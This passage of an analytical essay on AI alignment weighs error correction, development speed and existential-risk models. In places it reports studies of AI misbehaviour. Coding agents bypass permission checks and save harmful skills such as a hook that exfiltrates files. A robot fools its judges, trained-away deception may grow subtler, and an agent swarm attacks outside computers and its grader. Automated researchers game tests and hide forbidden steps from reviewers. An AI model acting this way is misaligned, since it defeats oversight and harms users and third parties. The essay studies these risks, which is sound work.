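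The evidence on transfer is mixed. The method that Claude agents found for supervising stronger models did not work on Anthropic's own systems, but hyperagents that had practised on research papers and robots did much better at grading mathematics than those that had not. Neither experiment tested the point in dispute, which is whether a system would behave differently once it had the power to do serious harm.

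Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a strategy for early general AI that depends on having non-critical tries. Even if nobody can solve alignment in advance, developers may be able to catch a misaligned model and correct it. The proposal makes building and testing safeguards for this purpose a top priority, and compares them to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. The loss of Viking 1 suggests that this plan can succeed only if the safeguards keep working when the model they are meant to correct has gone wrong.

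### Problems that nobody sees

Trial and error can stop working long before an AI is able to kill anyone. In a 2022 essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth observed that people solve most technical problems by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He thought humanity would probably survive if this worked for alignment. But it fails when people can't see a problem, because they don't know what to fix, however many times they try.

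Training can hide a problem, as happened with a simulated robot in 2017. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano, trained AI systems by asking people which of two short video clips showed better behaviour. One robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp to the people judging the clips. The researchers noticed and added lines to the picture so that the judges could see depth. If the researchers had missed this too, further training on the same judgements would have reinforced the behaviour.

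Repeated correction also changes which faults remain. If a system has 100 faults and its reviewers can recognise 80 of them, they may eventually remove all 80. Every later review will then find no faults, although the 20 that the reviewers cannot recognise are still there.

This makes Marks's argument about early deception less reassuring. When developers catch an AI deceiving them and train the behaviour away, they may end up with an honest AI or with one that deceives them better. Either could pass the test that caught the original deception. The developers would learn more by finding out why the AI deceived them, or by keeping some tests out of training.

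Christiano concedes that practical experience may not force anyone to solve alignment in time. Companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving it, so they may build dangerous systems while their products still sell well. He thinks this makes the problem vastly harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. Marks was less sure that companies could ignore alignment, since nobody can put an AI in charge of a power grid if it keeps doing unsafe things. That pressure would help with faults that cause trouble in daily use, but not with an AI that runs the grid safely until it has a reason to act unsafely.

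### How later versions inherit a flaw

The danger would remain after a successful first critical try. As another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, an AI that cares about people might still build a successor that does not. This is Turchin's problem of parent and child, and it could recur with every later successor. Present systems already pass flaws on to their successors, though with much less at stake.

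Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, explain the process through variation, selection and inheritance. They imagine two coding agents that each bypass a permission check to finish a task. One keeps no record, so the harm ends there. The other saves the workaround as a reusable skill, gets a high score and uses the skill again. If somebody then trains a model on records of this work, the model may learn the shortcut, and deleting the original skill would not remove it from the model.

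The survey also proposes a measure of whether an acceptance rule favours dangerous changes. Let r_k be the rate of harmful actions under candidate k, q_k the candidate's share among the proposals, and p_k its share after selection. The effect of selection on risk is then

(p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …) − (q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + …).

If two equally common candidates act harmfully 10% and 30% of the time, the average is 20%. A rule that always chooses the second candidate, perhaps because cutting corners raises its score, increases the rate by ten percentage points. Developers can calculate this increase only if they keep and test the rejected candidates too.

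Gong and colleagues' figures are illustrative, but Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured a real loss of safety during ordinary practice. Their coding agent worked on a standard set of software faults for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had used. Before practising, it refused 99.4% of requests to write harmful code. When given these summaries, it refused only 54.4%, and the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

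The agent's language model had not changed, so removing the summaries should restore its earlier behaviour. Restoring earlier behaviour is harder when practice changes the weights. Shao and colleagues also let models train themselves for 200 steps on coding problems the models had made up, and tested their safety every ten steps. Safety declined gradually, so the developers had no single bad step to find and undo.

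Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, traced individual harmful habits from the task where an agent learned them to a later one. In one example, a user asks a coding agent for a Git hook, a small program that runs automatically at certain points in a programmer's work. The hook sends private settings files to an outside address, and the user tells the agent to save it as standard practice. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the usual hooks in a new copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and sends the files out, although it handles the same request safely without the skill.

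Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for learning skills on sequences of 21 tasks. Blocks of three malicious tasks alternated with blocks of three harmless ones until the agent had done nine of each. The last three tasks were harmless and took place in a new session that kept only the saved skills. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Learning also made the agents better at harmless work in 15 combinations, so a developer who looked only at usefulness would often have approved of the learning.

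Half of the practice tasks were malicious, far more than an agent would normally encounter, and all the agents used the same language model. The experiment therefore shows how harm can spread through saved skills but not how often it would. Mao and colleagues also built a filter that examines each new skill and its history, deletes unsafe passages, and later retires skills that have led to harm. In tests with one of the agents, the filter reduced the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it sometimes deleted steps that harmless tasks needed.

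A flawed skill or model is harder to repair once others depend on it. Gong and colleagues recommend recording where every component came from, so that developers can find everything that descends from a bad one and retest it. But such a record shows only where a flaw might have spread. In an experiment they cite, researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the lists never mentioned them. A developer searching the lists for the cause would find nothing to delete. The effect did not generally appear between models with different starting points, but successive versions of one system often share a starting point.

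Developers can avoid tracing all the effects of a flaw by returning to a version from before it, but they then lose every improvement made since. If the flaw entered in version 12 and they discover it in version 40, they would have to return to version 11 and give up 29 versions of work. A company with rivals may prefer to patch version 40 and hope that it has found all the effects.

### What a rollback cannot restore

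If a robot crushes an object or bends its own gripper, a complete archive lets developers reload its earlier controller, but the damage remains, as Luo and colleagues point out. Replacing the gripper may not restore the robot's earlier performance either, because the earlier controller learned how much force to use with the old gripper.

Even the software may not revert cleanly, because an old controller can depend on a memory format or a model of the surroundings that later updates have replaced. Luo and colleagues therefore recommend restoring a whole set of compatible parts together.

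Somebody also has to notice that a rollback is needed, and a bad change can hide the evidence. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated study in which an agent saved a program for checking whether a robot's attempts had succeeded. The program approved 699 attempts, and 91% of those approvals were wrong. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the program. This was only one run, so other factors may have contributed to the poor result. But the run's records showed almost 700 successes, so they gave the agent no reason to undo the change.

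In other cases the damage keeps growing after the rollback. Gong and colleagues give the example of a power grid whose controller has adapted to ordinary days and become worse at handling rare emergencies. Once one failure starts causing others, restoring the previous controller does not stop the blackout from spreading.

Protection against this kind of harm has to be in place before the trial. One robotics method lets a robot explore only where it can return to a safe starting position with a chosen probability. Another trains a second controller to take over when the risk of damage gets too high. Luo and colleagues describe a system in which coding agents may change how robots train but cannot modify the services that keep the robots safe, reset them and check their results. Viking's software had no such protection to stop the battery update from affecting the antenna. These precautions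 limit what a robot can learn, because some of the most informative experiments may be ones it could not repeat if they went wrong.

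## Whether faster growth shortens the danger or adds to it

If protection has to be in place before a dangerous trial, people will be safer if it arrives sooner. Mathias Sundin, a Swedish technology writer and former member of parliament, used the seat belt to challenge the view that fast progress is dangerous. If it had been invented ten years earlier, he argued, that faster progress in car safety would have saved thousands of lives.

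A critic replied that the example concerns which technologies come first, not the overall pace. Cars had been on the roads for decades before seat belts became common. Introducing seat belts sooner would have saved lives, but more people would have died if only cars had come sooner. Sundin agreed that safety should not lag so far behind, and thought faster progress in safety technology was the best way to prevent such a lag.

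The overall pace can matter too. Suppose the first seat belts arrive 50 years after the first cars. If every invention arrives ten years sooner, that gap is unchanged. But if all technology advances twice as fast, people drive without seat belts for only 25 years. The economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, have modelled the same effect for dangers that could end civilisation.

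### State risk

In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) distinguish two kinds of danger. State risk builds up with each year that people spend at a level of technology, like the risk of nuclear war while nuclear weapons exist. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level, like the risk that physicists worried about before the first atomic bomb test. Bostrom drew this distinction in a 2014 book and called the second kind "step risk".

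Suppose first that all the danger is state risk. Each level of technology has a hazard rate, which is roughly the probability of an existential catastrophe per year at that level. The total hazard X is the sum of each level's hazard rate multiplied by the years spent at that level, and the probability of surviving every level is e^(−X). If technology takes 50 years to pass through a range of levels with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, that range adds 0.05 to X. At twice the speed, it adds only 0.025.

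Without such an acceleration, civilisation would still have to pass through the more dangerous levels, and would spend longer at each. People living through the acceleration might nevertheless think it had made them less safe, because those levels would arrive sooner.

This argument works only if the hazard rate eventually falls towards zero fast enough to keep X finite. Otherwise a catastrophe will happen sooner or later, and neither a temporary acceleration nor a halt to all progress can prevent it. With a permanent hazard rate of 0.1% a year, civilisation has a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years and a chance of about 1 in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000. Going back to the technology of 1924 might lower the danger at first, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

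### Why wealth might make people safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason to expect the hazard rate to fall is that richer societies will pay more for safety. In their model,

hazard rate = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, measured by how much society could consume, and x is the share of this that it does consume. It gives up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by not using risky technologies. The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale.

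In the main simulation, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles while consumption stays the same, x halves and the hazard rate is multiplied by 2 × (½)² = ½. A growing society can therefore become safer without cutting its consumption.

How much consumption a society gives up for safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. A poor society gains a lot from consuming more, so it accepts new technologies despite their dangers. A rich one gains less and has more to lose, so it starts to sacrifice consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have described for pollution. If γ is above 1, the danger falls fast enough for civilisation to have a chance of lasting survival. If γ is 1 or less, people want more consumption so strongly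 that a catastrophe is eventually certain, even under the policy they consider best.

With γ at 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, the simulated hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years. In the long run it falls by only 0.4% a year. The chance of surviving from today on is about 65%. A sudden leap to the technology of ten years from now would raise this by 0.7 percentage points. Permanently doubling the growth rate would at least halve X, raising the chance of survival to 81% or higher. These figures are illustrative, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs to make the pattern easy to see.

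The curve also assumes that someone weighs consumption against safety on behalf of everyone. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an earlier version of the model, objected that fear of being conquered can make countries build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) limits the result to cases where humans are still in charge and can coordinate. An AI that escaped human control would break the first condition, and a race between developers could break the second.

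### When moving faster is itself dangerous

Transition risk may not depend on speed. If every new technology is like one round of Russian roulette, the total danger depends on the number of rounds, not on how quickly they are played. But running several experiments at once might be more dangerous, or less, than running them in sequence. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore model the danger per year as proportional to speed^ζ, which makes the danger per unit of progress proportional to speed^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 2, for example, doubling the speed makes each year four times as dangerous and each unit of progress twice as dangerous.

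A simple sum, which is not from their paper and uses invented figures, shows what happens when both kinds of risk are present. Let g be the speed of progress and let the danger per year be a + b·g², where a is state risk and b·g² is transition risk. Dividing by g gives the danger per unit of progress:

a/g + b·g.

The total risk is smallest when g = √(a/b). With a = 0.02 and b = 0.005, the best speed is 2. At speed 1, state risk contributes 0.020 and transition risk 0.005, for a total of 0.025. At speed 2, each contributes 0.010, for a total of 0.020. At speed 4, state risk contributes only 0.005 but transition risk contributes 0.020, so the total is 0.025 again. Speeding up therefore makes a society safer until it reaches speed 2, and going faster than that adds to the risk.

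The best speed depends heavily on the exponent. If transition risk grows as g^1.5 instead of g², the best speed is 4, and if it grows as g^1.2, the best speed is about 12. If it grows in proportion to g, or more slowly, there is no best speed, and going faster always helps. Cutting the state risk to a quarter (a = 0.005) while keeping the original exponent lowers the best speed from 2 to 1. People who think the world is already very dangerous therefore have more reason to hurry than people who think it is fairly safe.

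In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog article, takes this version as support for always pressing ahead and argues that caution should mean steering, not slowing down. But the article also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner as saying that the safest rate can be finite if transition risk grows faster than speed. A society already above that rate would reduce its total risk by slowing down.

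Safety policy can change the result again. The table below gives their findings for γ above 1. The last column applies once society has begun to sacrifice consumption for safety. For transition risk, it covers only brief accelerations.

| How danger per year depends on speed | Effect of faster growth without a safety policy | Effect with the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ζ = 0, pure state risk) | Lowers total risk if X is finite | Lowers total risk, often by more |
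| In proportion (ζ = 1) | None | Lowers total risk |
| More than in proportion (ζ > 1) | Raises total risk | Lowers total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), and raises it if ζ is above |

With the simulation's values for β and γ, the threshold in the last row is 5. The threshold is this high because the model assumes that one cut in consumption protects against every danger present at the time. If two risky experiments take place in successive years, society has to cut its consumption in both years. If they take place together, one year's cut covers both. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that this assumption is realistic only for some precautions. Testing sewage for new diseases can give early warning of an accident at any number of laboratories, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

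### What is known about AI

Nobody has measured how the danger of developing AI changes with speed. In the earlier example of 200 trials, running them in a month instead of a year left the expected number of harmful changes at one, which corresponds to a ζ of 1. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, likewise assumes that the danger of building a stronger model depends on how far its capability advances, not on how fast. On that assumption, slowing down does not directly reduce transition risk, and it adds months of state risk.

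But a company in a hurry may also test less. Suppose running the trials twelve times as fast raises the share of harmful changes that testing misses from one in ten to three in ten. The danger per year is then 36 times as high, which corresponds to a ζ of about 1.4. Having less time to notice and fix errors could raise ζ further.

The strain on human review at Anthropic suggests how this could happen, but it does not show that more faults now get through. To estimate ζ, a company would have to compare how many serious faults got through per unit of progress at different speeds. Even then, it would learn little about faults much worse than any it had seen.

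### Jones's limits on acceptable risk

A society might accept more danger than it has to if the rewards were large enough. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a constant chance of killing everyone. The model leaves out the possibility of making the AI safer by waiting or spending money on the problem.

Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. In the United States it is about six, since people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. It rises as they get richer. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as

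annual risk × value of a year of life < growth rate.

If the risk is 1% a year, people should therefore use the AI until the value of a year of life reaches ten. With γ at 1, this value rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. With γ at 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today. It reaches ten after 4.5 years, when consumption is only 57% higher and the total risk of extinction is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, people should not use the AI at all, because 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

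In a second model, people take the whole risk at once when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk they should accept for different rewards, including an extreme case in which consumption becomes infinite:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
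| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because a lower risk of dying from disease counts the same in the model as a lower risk of dying in a catastrophe.

Giving more weight to future people can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not extend lives, because extinction would be a greater loss. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because all future generations would live longer too. Jones gives a simpler example in which the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles how long they live. Someone who only wanted to maximise the total number of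 years lived would accept a 50% risk of extinction for this gain.

These limits also depend on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider extinction worse, as Jones acknowledges, and would set lower limits.

### Bostrom's case for existing people

Counting only people who are alive now can make a very high risk look acceptable. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that they have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would cut their death rate to that of healthy 20-year-olds, giving them about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then increase their life expectancy if

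(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where p is the probability that it kills everyone. This is true for any p below 97%. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a fatal disease. The limit depends heavily on the promised cure, though. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years, although a very high initial risk can justify a longer one. Very fast safety progress favours an early launch because a short wait is enough, and so does very slow progress, because people gain little by waiting and may die first.

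In a simplified version of this calculation, the best time to launch depends heavily on whose welfare counts. Suppose the risk from launching starts at 50% and falls by a tenth every year. To maximise the life expectancy of existing people, society should wait about nine years, until the risk is 19%. To maximise only humanity's chance of long-term survival, society should weigh the falling risk against the other dangers to civilisation. If those amount to 0.1% a year, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, it should wait about 38 years, until the risk from launching is below 1%. By then about 60% of the people alive at the start would have died.

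Existing people would also disagree about when to launch. With the same falling risk, someone who expects to live another ten years should want to wait about four months, while someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait nearly 13 years. Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people who care mainly about the near future may want slower progress because it postpones the dangerous levels of technology, but in Bostrom's, such people often want faster progress because it could save them from dying of old age. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work, so his results do not show what timing would be best for humanity as a whole.

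In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before using it widely. Researchers could learn much faster during this pause because they could study the actual system instead of weaker ones. They could also run safety tests and launch early only if the results were good.

Bostrom's plan to pause late is much less attractive if a finished system is dangerous before anyone deploys it. Gan gives an example using risk estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It starts with a model whose hazard rate is about 0.2% a month. By the end of full-speed development, the hazard rate is high enough to make a catastrophe about 70% likely within a month. Half of this hazard comes from operating the model at all, so pausing for a month at that point would carry a risk of about 45%. If those estimates were right,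 it would be better to pause near the beginning. A late pause makes more sense if people can study the finished system while reliably containing it.

### When technology is not one quantity

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main results treat technology as one quantity, so progress brings new weapons and new defences forward together. But an AI might speed up dangerous technologies more than defences. Sundin thought that one technology was unlikely to get far ahead of the rest because inventions depend on each other. The Romans, for example, could not have had a Manhattan Project. But a smaller gap can still do harm, as it did when people drove cars for decades without seat belts.

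Suppose that at the present pace people will be able to make a new biological weapon in ten years and defend against it in eight. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the weapon becomes possible in five years and the defence in four, so the defence still comes first. But if AI makes research on the weapon five times as fast and only doubles the speed of work on the defence, perhaps because the defence requires factories and clinical trials, the weapon becomes possible in two years and the defence in four. People then have no defence for two years, whereas at the present pace they would have had one before the weapon was possible. If AI instead sped up work on the defence five times and research on the weapon only twice, it would make people safer.

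Trammell and Aschenbrenner include an extreme example of this problem. Protective measures improve on a fixed schedule that faster research cannot change. The danger grows with technology, but these measures reduce it in proportion to 1/(1 + t)², where t is time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is finite and civilisation may survive. If it grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, the total is infinite and a catastrophe is certain. Laws, treaties and public understanding may be partly like these measures, because people need time to agree on them however fast research moves.

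In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner listed the conditions under which somebody who wants only to reduce total risk should prefer faster AI. AI must speed up technology across the board. The danger must come mainly from the level of technology, or grow not much more than proportionally with the speed of progress. Policymakers must balance consumption and safety well. They add that the argument has no bearing on whether to slow particular parts of AI development or how strictly to regulate the use of AI.

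Popular accounts can leave out these conditions. *AI acceleration*, an article about the model in the newsletter Faster, please!, argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, completing them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure to danger. That is true if the steps are equally safe at both speeds, but that is disputed. The article ends by suggesting that slowing AI may be "the biggest risk of all", although the model supports this only if the conditions hold.

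Gan's model separates AI capability from knowledge of how to make AI safe, so a delay can reduce the danger even though speed has no direct effect on transition risk. In the example, full-speed development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Doing twelve months of safety research first would reduce this to 40%. Gan took this reduction from the AI Futures Project's judgement and used it to work out how productive safety research would have to be. If the research were half as productive and the risk at full speed were still 75%, the same delay would leave a risk of about 57%. If the research produced nothing, the delay would raise the risk slightly, to 76%. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of a catastrophe.

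## Whether error correction can keep pace

A month of safety research achieves more if the systems under study change little in that month. Suppose developers need three months to find and fix a serious flaw in an AI model. If new versions come out a year apart, the developers can repair each one nine months before the next appears. If new versions come out every month, three more will exist by the time the repair is ready. All three may have inherited the flaw through training data, code or saved skills, so the developers could have four models to repair instead of one.

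How bad this is depends on how much progress each monthly version contains. If the developers have only divided a year's progress into twelve versions, a quarter of a year's progress is built on the flaw. If each monthly version is as large an advance as a yearly one used to be, three years' progress at the old rate is built on it. This amount is the speed of progress multiplied by the time it takes to find and fix the flaw, so by this measure a company that moves twelve times as fast is no worse off if it also corrects its mistakes twelve times as fast.

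If every version brings two serious flaws and each flaw stays open for three months, yearly versions leave an average of half a flaw open at any time (2 × 0.25) and monthly versions leave six (24 × 0.25). This assumes that the developers can work on all six at once. If they can fix only 12 flaws a year, monthly versions add 12 to the backlog every year, and each flaw waits longer than the one before.

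AI can help correct errors, but it may not speed up every stage equally. Suppose two of the three months pass before the flaw causes noticeable trouble, and tracing and repairing it takes the third. An AI that traces and repairs flaws ten times as fast shortens the total only to 2.1 months, so with a new version every month, two more generations are still built on the flawed one. To do much better, the developers would have to find flaws before they cause trouble.

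The speed of correction also depends on what else a company's staff are doing. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved people to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is not a good measure of how serious the issues were, but it suggests a large backlog at a company that takes more interest in safety than most.

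### Why correction might fall behind

Tom Davidson gave a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 about the risks of very fast progress. He used "AGI" for an AI that can do all the cognitive work of an AI company's researchers, and thought software progress might become ten times as fast once AGI exists. By software progress he meant every source of improvement except additional computing power.

Training algorithms had been getting about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Ten years of this progress in a single year would make them about 10,000 times as efficient, which Davidson compared to going from GPT-2 to almost GPT-4. This time, the progress would start from a system that already matched the company's own researchers.

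He accepted that improvements might get harder to find, but used an example to show why this need not slow progress down. One AI writes three research papers in three months, and the results let two copies run on the same machines. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish them in two months, so progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, so progress slows. His data, from image-recognition programs, were close to the borderline between speeding up and slowing down. But he pointed out that even if progress soon slowed, it could first be ten times as fast as before for a period.

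He worried that this period of fastest progress would come just as AI systems were becoming more dangerous and their faults harder to find. An AI able to replace its makers may also be able to manipulate people, design new weapons or coordinate with other AIs in unexpected ways, and developers cannot reliably predict which of these abilities will appear. Around the same time, people may lose the ability to understand what the AI is doing, so safety methods that rely on human judgement could stop working.

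In the earlier example, versions would come closer together while flaws would take longer to correct. If versions come every two months instead of every twelve, and a flaw takes six months to correct instead of three, three generations will follow the flawed one by the time it is repaired.

Davidson proposed two warning signs. The first was software progress in less than 18 months that would have taken three years at the 2020 to 2023 pace. The second was an AI that could carry out a wide range of difficult research tasks by itself. Under his proposal, a company that saw either sign should pause unless it had certain protections, such as outside approval for its riskiest decisions, security that could withstand a hostile state, and checks to stop an AI from sabotaging its successors. He also wanted companies to state how fast they could safely go with their existing precautions.

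METR found that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before, which is close to the first sign. The comparison is rough because METR used a later baseline and looked at the models as a whole, not at software alone. Some of the protections are also starting to appear. Anthropic now gives METR's evaluators access similar to that of its employees, though they only report on what the company does, and it doesn't need their approval.

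### Why speed might help correction

The best argument for continuing quickly is that the same progress that creates the danger also provides the means of correcting mistakes. More capable AI can do more safety research, and people learn things from using it that they could not have learned by waiting. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument for releasing a series of gradually more powerful systems, so that people and institutions would have time to adapt. He also thought that starting sooner would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later.

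Frequent small releases can make faults easier to trace. If a yearly version with twelve large changes misbehaves, any of them could be the cause, whereas developers who released the changes one at a time would probably check the latest one first. Failures may also appear while the systems are still too weak to do much harm.

An incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, fits this description. A swarm of agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to break into the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. He fears that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

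The incident was therefore a useful early warning that nobody could have had without building such agents. Whether it makes people safer depends on how soon they finish acting on it. On Amodei's estimate, AI companies have time to spare if they need three months to understand what went wrong and prevent it from happening again, but if they need a year, the more dangerous swarm could arrive first.

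Amodei also thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have been nearly useless. Models could not yet deceive people effectively or act coherently in the world, so using them to learn about such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show these behaviours, so researchers could use the extra time from a slowdown to study them. This argument supports having moved fast earlier, but Amodei concludes that now is the time to slow down.

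According to the argument about unused computing power, a delay may postpone progress without making it more gradual. Suppose the computing power available to a company doubles every year. If the company trains a larger model each year, each model uses twice as much computing power as the last, and the company can look for problems after each step. If it stops training for two years while chip production continues, its next model could use four times as much computing power as the last, with no intermediate model to check for problems. New ideas can also accumulate, as gw thinks they did at OpenAI before its pretraining loss suddenly fell.

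But a company that has waited two years doesn't have to use all the computing power that has accumulated at once. It could train a model with twice the computing power, test it, and only then go to four times, and a law could require this. The argument is stronger against a halt that ends suddenly, perhaps because an agreement collapses and everybody rushes to catch up. It is weaker if the delay also slows chip production, since less computing power accumulates.

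### Slow adoption as protection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect that people will have time to correct mistakes however fast the models improve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. In their view, somebody has to turn a better method into a product, and organisations then have to change how they operate, which happens at a human pace. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, as in medicine, because regulators and professionals demand evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that make society resilient, much as Wildavsky did.

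For many uses of AI, this still looks reasonable. A hospital can keep its old procedures for years after a better model appears, and can stop using a system that makes bad recommendations. Capable models still need a lot of checking, as METR's study of software fixes showed.

AI companies, though, can start using new models sooner than hospitals can. OpenAI and Anthropic already use their own models for much of their research and programming. An AI company can give a new model to its researchers within days, without first having to build a product, find a customer or satisfy a regulator. A flaw can therefore pass through several generations of models before the first of them reaches an ordinary office.

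Slow adoption also does little to protect people from attacks by an AI they don't use. The swarm in the Hugging Face incident targeted computers whose owners had not chosen to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger for mistakes in using AI than for mistakes in building it, and self-improvement mostly concerns building.

### AI systems that do safety research

If AI speeds up AI development, it will have to speed up error correction by a similar amount for correction to keep pace. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives this as the reason for automating safety research. The company has since had some success with this automation where researchers can measure the result they want.

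In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), inventing facts and helping with harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and saw the model's scores on three to five tests. It then posted the method and scores where the other agents could build on them.

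The scoring made it hard for a method to do well overall by improving on only one test. A method's score on each test was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect score that it closed, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third has an ordinary average of 53%, but its geometric mean is zero. The researchers also rejected methods that noticeably damaged the model's general abilities, and kept another test hidden from the agents.

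The agents made progress on all ten problems. On each problem, their top method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test, and the methods chosen for further study still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150.

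The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents repeatedly tested and revised their ideas, which the people could not do. The winning method was also the best of about 150, so luck raised its score. If random variation typically moved a score by 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods would appear about 8 points better than it was. The experiment is stronger evidence that agents can easily try many methods than that they have better ideas than experts.

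The researchers detected and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs (about 38). Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate the test, and some hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. A rate of 2.4% is manageable when another system can read the code and a hidden test can check the result, but the number of cheats the reviewers missed is unknown.

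Chen and colleagues chose problems with measurable results partly because these are safer to automate, citing a warning from Bowkis and colleagues (2026) about safety work that is hard to supervise. If people can't judge an AI's research well, its mistakes can go unnoticed, and developers may rely on a safety method that does not work. This could be worse than having no result, because developers would be more willing to build the next model. Mistakes could go unnoticed even if the AI were not hostile, because it could share its reviewers' blind spots or be wrong in a way that looked convincing.

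Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides this work into running experiments, working out what to aim for and how to measure it, and making particular systems more aligned. He considers experiments the most obvious fit for today's AI. The LessWrong author frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, similarly thinks people can hand over any task with an easily verified score, even to an AI they do not trust. But people still have to decide which scores matter and judge whether a safety method will keep working on more intelligent models, which no test on current models can settle.

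Judging research proposals is an example of work without a verifiable score. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to rate proposals for experiments, discuss their disagreements and revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs in which the researchers strongly preferred one proposal. The best model they tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would do so 77% of the time.

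Random guessing would score 50% on average, and on 92 pairs it would do at least as well as Fable 5 about 4% of the time. The model's judgement was probably better than chance, but not by much. Agreement with experts is also an imperfect standard, because the experts could be wrong about which research will matter.

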